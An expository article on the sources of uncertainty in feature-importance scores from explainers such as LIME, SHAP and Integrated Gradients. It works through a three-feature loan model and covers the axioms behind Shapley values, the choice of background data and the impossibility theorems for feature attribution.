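# Communicating uncertainty in feature-importance explanations of machine learning models

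## What a feature-importance score is and where its uncertainty comes from

A feature-importance score is a number that represents how much one input feature contributed to a machine learning model's output. The features are the facts the model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income or a patient's temperature, and the output is its prediction, often a probability. Many models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow step by step, so developers, lenders and doctors use a second procedure, an explainer, which feeds the model altered inputs, records how the output changes and computes a score for each feature. Two especially common explainers are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting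 Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

Users mostly see feature-importance scores as a bar chart with one bar per feature and no margin of error, even though the scores are estimates. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) objected that SHAP and related methods rely on small random samples and that the papers proposing them did not quantify the resulting uncertainty. Sampling is only one of several sources of uncertainty in a score.

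### Explaining one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that help a person understand how the parts of one input relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explainer lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge. Such a list can also help people spot a bad model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Yet for one post, their explanation method, LIME, gave high scores to "Posting" and "Host", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class.

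These are local scores, because they concern one input. A global score summarises a feature's role over many inputs. The usual SHAP method, described in *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), is to average the absolute values of the local scores over a sample of inputs. Using absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but it discards the direction of the effect. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can have the largest global score and no overall direction. Their example is a feature that enters the model as a square, so that high and low values both push the output up.

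### How LIME and SHAP compute a score

LIME approximates the model near one input with something simple enough to read. It describes the input $x$ as a set of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a text. It then switches off random subsets of the parts, which produces perturbations, and runs the model on each one. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs, counting perturbations close to $x$ more heavily than distant ones. Its objective is

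$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for the perturbation $z$, $z'$ is the list of parts left on, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's estimate of that output. The squared difference between $f(z)$ and $g(z')$ is the error of the estimate. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ between $z$ and $x$ grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The penalty $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ parts to have nonzero coefficients in $g$, and these coefficients are the scores.

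SHAP starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are now the $d$ features and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is its average effect over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

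$N$ is the set of all features, and $T$ is a coalition, a group of features already present when feature $i$ is added. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$. The bracketed term is the change in the output when $i$ is added to $T$. The scores add up to the output for this input minus a base value, which is the output when no feature is present.

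The formula needs $v(T)$, the output when only the features in $T$ are present, and most models cannot run with features missing. SHAP gets round this with background data, a set of other rows, often taken from the training data. It keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $T$, copies the remaining values from a background row, runs the model on the mixture, and repeats this for every background row:

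$$v(T)=\text{average over background rows } z \text{ of } f(x_T,\,z_{\text{rest}}).$$

The SHAP documentation calls this "integrating out features". Lundberg and Lee's original definition differs slightly because it averages only over rows that resemble the applicant on the features in $T$. They reach the simpler version by assuming the features are independent.

### A loan application worked through

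Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explain background data with an applicant who has three features: payment history, savings and loan size. The same three features are enough to show how a score comes about and how easily it moves. Take a model that estimates the probability of repayment as

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4\cdot P\cdot S + 0.2\cdot L,$$

where $P$ is 1 for a good payment history, $S$ is 1 for savings and $L$ is 1 for a small loan, and each is 0 otherwise. Payment history and savings help only in combination. The applicant has all three, so $f = 0.7$. The background data consist of four people, written as $(P,S,L)$: A is $(0,0,0)$, B is $(1,0,0)$, C is $(0,1,0)$ and D is $(0,0,1)$. The model gives 0.1 for A, B and C and 0.3 for D. Their average, 0.15, is the base value, which leaves 0.55 for the three features to share.

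Setting payment history ($P$) to 1 in all four background rows raises the average output from 0.15 to 0.25, a gain of 0.10. If the rows already have the applicant's savings, the same change raises it from 0.25 to 0.55, a gain of 0.30. The gain is 0.10 if the rows already have only the small loan, and 0.30 if they have both. The three features can be added in six orders. Payment history comes first in two of them, second after savings in one, second after the small loan in one, and last in two. Its Shapley value is the average gain over the six orders, (2 × 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.30) / 6 = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.20 for savings and 0.15 for the small loan.

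Merrick and Taly prove that the scores against several background rows are the average of the scores against each row alone, which gives a shorter way to calculate them. Against B, for example, payment history scores zero because B's history is as good as the applicant's, and savings get the whole 0.40.

| Compared with | Output for the comparison | Payment history | Savings | Small loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
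| A (0,0,0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B (1,0,0) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C (0,1,0) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| D (0,0,1) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A and B only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A and C only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Real background data run to thousands of rows, so software usually draws a sample. Suppose it draws two of the four. If it picks A and B, savings rank first and payment history last, but if it picks A and C, the ranking reverses. The model, the applicant and the prediction of 0.7 are the same in both cases, and the arithmetic is correct. Of the six possible pairs, two rank savings above payment history, two rank payment history above savings, and two rank them equally. A loan officer who ran the explainer once would see only one of these results, with no indication that a different sample could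 have changed it.

The table also shows variation that is not error. Payment history's score of 0.20 is the average of 0.00, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. This spread remains when SHAP uses every row, because the feature matters in comparisons with some people but not with others. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of day had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single rows. Its average score was still close to zero because positive and negative scores cancelled.

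A feature can rank differently in local and global scores. Consider a second applicant who has only the small loan, so the model gives 0.3. Against all four background rows, this applicant's scores are 0 for payment history, 0 for savings and 0.15 for the small loan. Averaging each feature's scores over the two applicants gives global scores of 0.15 for the small loan and 0.10 for each of the others. The small loan therefore ranks first globally, though it ranked last for the first applicant.

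### Five sources of uncertainty

*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of explanation methods that account for uncertainty, cites an earlier scheme that locates uncertainty in the data, the model, the explanation method and the human. For feature-importance scores, it is useful to divide the explanation method into three sources, because extra computing time affects them very differently: its random draws, its definition of what it estimates, and the decision to use it instead of another method. Errors in the input and the choice of model bring the total to five.

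The most familiar source of uncertainty is random sampling. LIME draws its perturbations at random. SHAP draws background rows and, when there are many features, coalitions too, since their number doubles with each added feature. A German credit dataset used by Hwang and colleagues has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, but their explainer was limited to 1,024. More computation reduces this kind of uncertainty. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. In the bicycle model, 100 background rows gave the hour of day a score of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, Merrick and Taly narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1, which excludes the first estimate of −10.

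The obstacle is computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit cases once, with only 100 background rows. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, takes much less time, and LIME's documentation lists a setting for it. But a fixed seed repeats the same draws every time without reducing their error. In the loan example, this would mean always drawing A and B.

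Every explainer has a target quantity, the exact number that its estimates would reach with unlimited draws. Computation cannot settle what that target should be. For SHAP, the background data are part of the target's definition, so the error in a score computed from A and B depends on whom the bank wants to compare the applicant with. The score of 0.10 for payment history has a sampling error of 0.10 if the bank wants to compare her with all four people, but it is exactly right if the bank has decided to compare her with A and B only. The R package *kernelshap* by default returns exact values for up to eight features, but according to its documentation they are exact only "with respect to the selected background data".

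Merrick and Taly show how the choice of comparison group changes the scores in a real lending dataset. Their model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for an applicant with a high income, enough for a rejection. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, income, credit score and the ratio of debt to income all received scores of 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, the scores were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The confidence intervals extended less than 0.001 to either side, so sampling cannot account for these small differences. Somebody who asks why the bank turned an applicant down probably has the comparison with accepted applicants in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi show more generally in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that one prediction can have many Shapley values, depending on how the explainer treats the model and the data, even though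 a theorem singles out the Shapley value as the only fair division.

LIME has a similar problem, because its scores depend on the size of the neighbourhood. For the loan applicant, we can avoid sampling by including each of the eight on-off combinations of the three features once. If squared distance equals the number of features switched off, payment history gets a coefficient of $0.4/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is almost 0.40 for a very narrow neighbourhood and almost 0.20 for a very wide one. Zhang, Song and colleagues found the same dependence by experiment in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They built artificial data with eight features, in which some features divided the cases into six groups and three features mattered inside each group. For one case, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the groups when it used its default spread of perturbations. When it used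 a tenth of that spread, it selected the three that mattered inside the case's own group. They also ran LIME 100 times per case with the same settings, and the selected features varied. This is evidence against Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 expectation that LIME would be fairly robust to sampling noise.

Scores can also be wrong because of errors in the measured input, which arise outside the explainer. Suppose a clerk missed the applicant's savings account and entered $S=0$, which lowers the model's output from 0.7 to 0.3. Computed against all four background rows, the scores become 0.05 for payment history, −0.05 for savings and 0.15 for the small loan. The score for payment history falls by three quarters, even though the clerk recorded that feature correctly, because this model counts a good history only alongside savings. Using more draws would only estimate the wrong scores more precisely.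 An analyst can recompute the scores for each plausible value of the doubtful entry to see how much they change, but would need a better measurement to find out which value is correct.

Then there is the model itself. Several models often predict about equally well on the same task, and researchers call the collection of them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose the bank had trained a second model,

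$$f_2 = 0.1 + 0.2\cdot L + 0.4\cdot P\cdot S\cdot L.$$

The second model gives the same output as the first for A, B, C, D and the applicant, so these five people give us no reason to prefer either model. The models differ only for someone with a good payment history and savings who wants a large loan. SHAP creates such people when it mixes the applicant's values with background values. With all four background rows, the second model's SHAP scores are 0.13 for payment history, 0.13 for savings and 0.28 for the small loan, which moves from last place to first.

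Whether differences between models' scores count as uncertainty depends on the claim being made. Someone auditing the model that the bank actually uses can ignore a rival model's scores. But those scores matter a great deal to someone claiming that loan size drives repayment, or that it would still rank first after next month's retraining. Spending more computing time on one model does not reduce this uncertainty. Training many models shows how wide the range of scores is, but not which model is right. When an organisation reruns its whole pipeline, including training, both retraining and the explainer's sampling can change the scores. Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for materially different scores from one explainer on the same query. On their smaller datasets, retraining generally contributed more to it than sampling did.

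The last of the five sources of uncertainty is the choice of method. LIME with $\sigma=1$, again using all eight combinations, gives the loan applicant 0.29 for payment history, 0.29 for savings and 0.20 for the small loan, while SHAP with all four background rows gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. Neither calculation involves chance, so more computation would not reduce the difference. Researchers call this method disagreement. It overlaps with the question of the target quantity, since two explainers usually differ because they estimate different things. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey compare the main families of methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They want studies to report those assumptions along with the scores.

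### Uncertain scores and uncertain predictions

In the loan example, the prediction stayed at 0.7 while the scores changed places. The scores can also be exact while the prediction is uncertain. Löfström and colleagues use sales forecasts to illustrate the two usual kinds of prediction uncertainty. An 80% chance that a car will beat its quarterly target reflects market fluctuations that more data would not remove. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. An estimated 20% chance for a newly launched car may be badly wrong because the car has little sales history. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more data would reduce it.

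An ordinary chart of scores shows neither kind of uncertainty. Zhu, Bounia and colleagues note in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) that SHAP and LIME scores often ignore how uncertain the prediction is. Hwang and colleagues found that confident predictions do not always come with more dependable scores. Scores tended to vary more for predictions near the middle of the scale, but on one credit dataset several models showed the opposite pattern.

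Another technique, with a confusingly similar name, attributes a prediction's uncertainty to the input features to show which ones make the prediction uncertain. One method in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reconstructs the input and treats the reconstruction error for each feature as that feature's share of the uncertainty. A variant multiplies each error by the feature's importance. The resulting scores don't give a margin of error for the original importance scores.

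### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little the scores change when someone recomputes the explanation or alters the input slightly. Faithfulness is how well the scores describe what the model does. A stable explanation can lack faithfulness. For the loan model, LIME with a very wide neighbourhood and, as before, all eight on-off combinations returns 0.20 for each of the three features on every run, so the scores are perfectly stable under reruns. Yet the linear model behind them is off by 0.1 on all eight combinations, and puts the applicant herself at 0.6 instead of 0.7, because it cannot represent that payment history and savings have an effect only in combination.

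Narrowing the neighbourhood improves the fit near the applicant but worsens it further away. The coefficients approach 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, which correctly give the drop in repayment probability when the applicant loses any one of her three advantages. For a person with none of them, the same coefficients imply a repayment probability of −0.3, whereas the model gives 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is strongly non-linear even near the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing the result to the user. Kim and colleagues do something similar for global explanations. They report the share of the variation in the model's outputs that their linear summary reproduces, and separately how much its coefficients change when they resample the data. For the wide-neighbourhood fit to the loan model, that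 share would be 75%, which would show a poor fit that identical reruns could not reveal.

Shrinking SHAP's background data can also make its scores more stable without making them more accurate. Hwang and colleagues replaced the background rows with a small set of cluster centres. The scores then barely changed between runs, but in many settings they were further from the full-background scores than scores computed from random samples were. Instability is not always a defect. If a model treats two nearly identical applicants very differently, a faithful explainer has to give them different scores, and smoothing away the difference would hide something the applicants might want to know.

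## Why SHAP, LIME and other methods each claim to be right

SHAP, LIME and gradient methods each have a different justification for their scores. SHAP's is a theorem that only one set of scores satisfies a few rules for dividing a prediction among the features. LIME's is how closely a simple model fits the complex one near a single input. Gradient methods calculate scores from the model's own derivatives, so they don't need a simple model. Each justification is sound, yet one loan applicant's score for payment history can double from one method to another.

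### The axioms behind SHAP

In the theory that Shapley published in 1953, a game is a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(T)$ of every coalition $T$, with nothing for the empty coalition. In SHAP, $v(T)$ is the output with only the features in $T$ present, minus the base value. A rule gives each player, here each feature, a share. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out the four standard axioms, the properties such a rule should have:

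- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$, the payoff of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players get equal shares if each adds the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of the shares in those two.

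Shapley proved that, for a fixed, finite set of players, exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms for every possible $v$. SHAP uses this rule, which averages over all orders of the players.

The proof that no other rule qualifies relies on what Sarpong and Commey call a basis argument, which can be done by hand for the loan example. The loan model gives everyone 0.1, plus 0.4 for a good payment history combined with savings and 0.2 for a small loan. The applicant has all three. The baseline is a single person who has none of them, $(0,0,0)$, so the base value is 0.1. The applicant's game is the sum of two simpler games. The first has value 0.4 when payment history and savings are both present, and 0 otherwise. The small loan is a null player in this game and the other two features are symmetric, so efficiency forces a share of 0.2 each. The second game has value 0.2 when the small loan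 is present, and 0 otherwise, so the small loan gets the full 0.2. By linearity, the three features score 0.2 each. Every game breaks down into pieces like these, some with negative weights, so the axioms determine every score.

Lundberg and Lee used a different set of properties for SHAP. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, and missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They considered symmetry redundant. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a rule that always adds the features in the same order. For the loan applicant, adding payment history, then savings, then small loan gives them scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. These scores have all three of Lundberg and Lee's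 properties, but two interchangeable features get different scores. The theorem holds if symmetry is restored as an axiom.

A more serious limit is that the theorem takes $v$ as given. Lundberg and Lee stated their result "for a given simplified input mapping", so someone must already have decided what the model receives when features are absent. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg, Erion and Lee described SHAP as the only possible consistent, locally accurate method that obeys missingness "and uses conditional dependence to measure missingness". That last condition selects a value function, and no axiom justifies the choice. According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), the axioms govern only how to combine the values of $v$, and no way of combining them can correct a badly chosen $v$. The same paper ranks efficiency above the other axioms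 because efficiency ties the scores to the prediction the user wants to break down.

### Close fit and derivatives

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME's explanations to be readable and to match the model closely near one input. Neither goal requires the scores to add up to the prediction, a property called efficiency. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights, error measure and penalty were chosen heuristically, and they derived the one weighting under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values. A defender of LIME can answer that this matters only to someone who wants efficiency. A user who wants to know how the model treats people similar to the applicant may prefer a good local fit.

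Gradient methods start from the derivative, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. Computing it requires no perturbations or background data, but the model's output must change smoothly, which excludes decision trees. The loan features are always 0 or 1, but the formula also works for values in between. Its derivative with respect to payment history is 0.4 times savings, which is 0.4 for the applicant and 0 for someone without savings. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over many slightly noisy copies of the input to even out local irregularities.

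Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line instead, from a comparison input $x'$, known as the baseline, to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The derivative for payment history rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 on the way from $(0,0,0)$ to the applicant, so its average is 0.2, the same as the SHAP score.

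Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value computed against a single baseline can give different scores, although each has a uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms when features are continuous, so a uniqueness result needs extra axioms. One extra axiom requires that scores not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we also require that a feature's score never falls as its value rises, in any model whose output never falls as that value rises, the only solution is the Shapley value against a single baseline. If we instead require that scores be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, the only solution is Integrated Gradients. For example, the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$ outputs 216 for an input of 5 and 1. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values divide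 this output into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

### Three sets of scores for one applicant

The simplest explainer replaces one feature at a time with its comparison value and records the drop in the output. Removing the loan applicant's good payment history lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.3, as does removing her savings. Replacing her small loan with a large one lowers it to 0.5. The LIME calculation here omits the complexity penalty, includes each of the eight on-off combinations once, and divides a perturbation's weight by three for every feature changed. The comparison row is $(0,0,0)$ throughout.

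| Explainer | Payment history | Savings | Small loan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| LIME | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One feature at a time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All three explainers give the small loan the same score because its effect does not depend on the other features. Their scores for payment history differ because it is worth 0.4 to an applicant with savings and nothing to one without, and each explainer averages these two cases in different proportions. Savings come before payment history in half of SHAP's orders, so SHAP gives payment history 0.2. LIME gives combinations with savings three times as much weight as those without, so its score is three quarters of 0.4, or 0.3. Replacing one feature at a time leaves the applicant's savings in place, so payment history gets the full 0.4. All nine scores are exact, so more computation cannot determine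 which proportion is correct.

The user's question can decide between the methods. SHAP divides among the features the 0.6 by which the applicant's prediction exceeds the comparison person's. Replacing one feature at a time tells an applicant how far her prediction would fall if she lost her good payment history. The scores from this method add up to 1.0 rather than 0.6, because the 0.4 that payment history and savings contribute jointly is counted twice. LIME gives the slopes of the straight-line model that fits best when cases close to the applicant are given the most weight. That model puts the applicant at 0.675, close to the true 0.7, and the comparison person at −0.125, far from the true 0.1. LIME and the one-at-a-time method satisfy symmetry, null player and linearity here, so Shapley's theorem excludes them only because they fail efficiency.

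### How to fill in absent features

Even people who agree to use SHAP have to choose what values the model receives for absent features. Marginal filling-in takes them from any background row. Conditional filling-in, which Lundberg and Lee's original definition requires, takes them only from rows that match the applicant on the features present. The two methods give the same scores when the features are independent.

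The choice between marginal and conditional filling-in can reverse a ranking. In the loan example, each of the four background people has at most one of the applicant's three advantages. Conditional filling-in can't be computed from these four alone, because none of them has both a good payment history and savings. Adding the applicant as a fifth row solves this. The base value is now 0.26, which leaves 0.44 to divide among the three features. Marginal filling-in gives 0.16 to payment history, 0.16 to savings and 0.12 to the small loan. Conditional filling-in gives 0.13, 0.13 and 0.18, so the small loan moves from last place to first. The two people with small loans have an average output of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the two with good payment histories, so learning that someone has a small loan raises the expected output more.

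Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional SHAP mainly because it can give a score to a feature the model never uses. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten features for each patient. The model used only three of the features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to all ten. A fairness auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model uses a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with continuous features. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, the first feature added leaves only that patient in the data. That feature then gets all the credit, and averaging over every order in which features can be added gives them all the same score, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches helps, but in the diabetes data the scores depended on how near a match had to be.

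*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reduces the problem to two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and a model that returns the first. When both are 1, the conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25, and the marginal scores are 0.5 and 0. The second feature has no effect on the model, but knowing it reveals the first, so it does affect $v$. The conditional scores therefore still satisfy the null player axiom.

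Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for marginal filling-in. The model's output depends only on the income that a clerk types into the computer, not on the person's real income. Changing one typed entry doesn't change the others, so the absent features should keep their usual distribution, without being matched to the features that are present. This requires no knowledge of how income, savings and debt affect one another in the world. If they are right, the marginal method that Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation was the correct definition, and researchers who worked on better conditional estimates were moving away from it.

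*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-written by both inventors of SHAP, argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application, and that scores for a rejected loan applicant should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on LendingClub loans, set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages one by one, and measured the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster with marginal scores. This result was close to guaranteed, because the marginal score in a linear model is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average.

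Their case for being true to the data comes from biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional scores give credit to relevant genes that the model dropped. But marginal scores also did better with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

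Marginal filling-in also has a drawback: it feeds the model combinations that may never occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight. The training data do not constrain the model's output for such combinations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another method, which uses knowledge of how the features cause one another. For two features, its scores equal the marginal scores if the features have a common cause, and the conditional scores if they influence each other in a cycle. If one feature causes the other, the scores can differ from both.

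*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the matter as a source of controversy. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Chen and colleagues use "interventional" for marginal filling-in, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for following the causal structure among the features. Conditional filling-in also has a drawback in the scientific work for which Chen and colleagues recommend it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) examines a common global version of the Shapley value, in which a feature gets zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature, so a scientist hoping to discard irrelevant features would find very few zeros. For explaining one prediction of one particular model, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, provided that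 the model behaves sensibly on the artificial combinations of feature values.

### Explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight explainers, among them LIME, SHAP's regression version, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a linear model to the complex one. They differ in the neighbourhood, meaning which altered inputs count and how much, and in whether the linear model has to match outputs or derivatives. For the loan applicant, SHAP and LIME fit the same eight outputs with these weights:

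| Features kept | Model's output | Weight in SHAP | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.7 | must fit exactly | 1 |
| Payment history, savings | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payment history, small loan | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Savings, small loan | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payment history | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Savings | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Small loan | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| None | 0.1 | must fit exactly | 1/27 |

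SHAP has to match the model at both ends, which is equivalent to the efficiency property, so its errors in between are larger. LIME can have a large error at the far end, where its weight is only 1/27.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the best linear model. In the loan example that distance is 0.1, because every linear model misses at least one of the eight outputs by 0.1 or more. If the model were itself linear, the distance would be zero. There is therefore no best explanation unless a neighbourhood is specified. The theorem also explains why methods disagree, since two explainers can each be accurate in their own neighbourhood and still give different scores.

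Han and colleagues propose choosing between explainers by testing whether they return the coefficients of a linear model. With continuous features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Suppose a linear model adds 0.002 to its output for every thousand euros of income, and an applicant earns 50,000. A gradient method scores income at 0.002, and the others score it at 0.1. Han and colleagues count the 0.1 as a failure, but it is the right answer for an applicant who asks how much her income contributed. Their test suits people who want to know how much another thousand euros would change the output.

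In their experiments, which explainers performed best depended on how the features were altered. They explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy for 100 cases, altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed, with less change counting as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration will favour the explainers built around it.

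### The impossibility theorems

Even an exact score for a well-defined target can fail to answer the question people have. Suppose another bank's model adds the 0.4 when the applicant has either a good payment history or savings, instead of requiring both. It also gives the applicant 0.7 and the comparison person 0.1, and SHAP again returns 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Losing her good payment history would lower the model's output by 0.4 at the first bank but would not change it at the second, and SHAP's scores don't show this difference. Replacing one feature at a time does show it, but at the second bank this method gives both payment history and savings a score of zero, even though losing both would lower the output by 0.4.

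*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) generalizes this kind of example to every explainer that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An explainer is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline data. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in Shapley's axiom. It means that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

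A user sees a score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for instance whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the output. If the user tosses a coin, the probability of being right when the first description is true and the probability of being right when the second is true add up to 1. By the theorem, no decision rule based only on the score can guarantee a higher sum. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away, where some of the baseline data lie. In a model with one feature, the score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline data. Changing the model elsewhere changes that average, and so can produce any score without affecting the model's behavior near the input.

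This is possible under two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously, with some baseline data outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the class of possible models must include the bent ones. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most explainers give the right answer for them.

The guarantee covers the worst case, which may not arise in practice because nobody trains a model to deceive SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to meet this objection in two ways. First, they proved that for a simple family of random curves with one feature, the score and the slope disagree in sign in a quarter to a half of cases. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each explainer's scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive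 to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no explainer did well on images.

These experiments support the theorem for questions about changing one feature at a time. The main results cover changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, and Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results with limits from 1% to 50%. Their SHAP scores for tabular data came from samples of 100 background rows, so part of the failure may be sampling error. The theorem and experiments count against a common way of reading SHAP scores, but not against using SHAP to divide up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on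 patients' survival, a conclusion that such values do not justify.

They also describe what remains possible. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the model is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs and check the outputs. Their example tests whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

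Later work confirms the difficulty in other ways. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to show that local explanations carry no information about a potentially complex model unless someone also guarantees that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. In the loan example, if the bank could assure the applicant that no two features interact, she could read her score of 0.2 as the amount the model's output would fall if she lost her good payment history. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes the problem to Shapley's linearity axiom, which forces very different games to have the same scores. Any game with three or more players can be altered so that a different order of adding the players becomes the best one while every Shapley value stays the same.

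*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about a separate problem, the existence of several equally good models. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking without ties therefore can't be both faithful and stable, though one that allows ties can avoid the contradiction. The proof was checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, which rules out errors in the derivation, but experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular pair of models fits the assumptions.

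### What an error bar can express

An error bar shows how far an estimate may lie from one fixed number, so it suits any conflict between scores that estimate the same thing. In the loan example, drawing two of the four background rows gives payment history a score of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, all estimates of 0.2. Scores vary in a similar way when SHAP draws coalitions at random or LIME draws perturbations at random. An error bar can also show how a score varies across retrained models, as long as it is labelled as covering several models.

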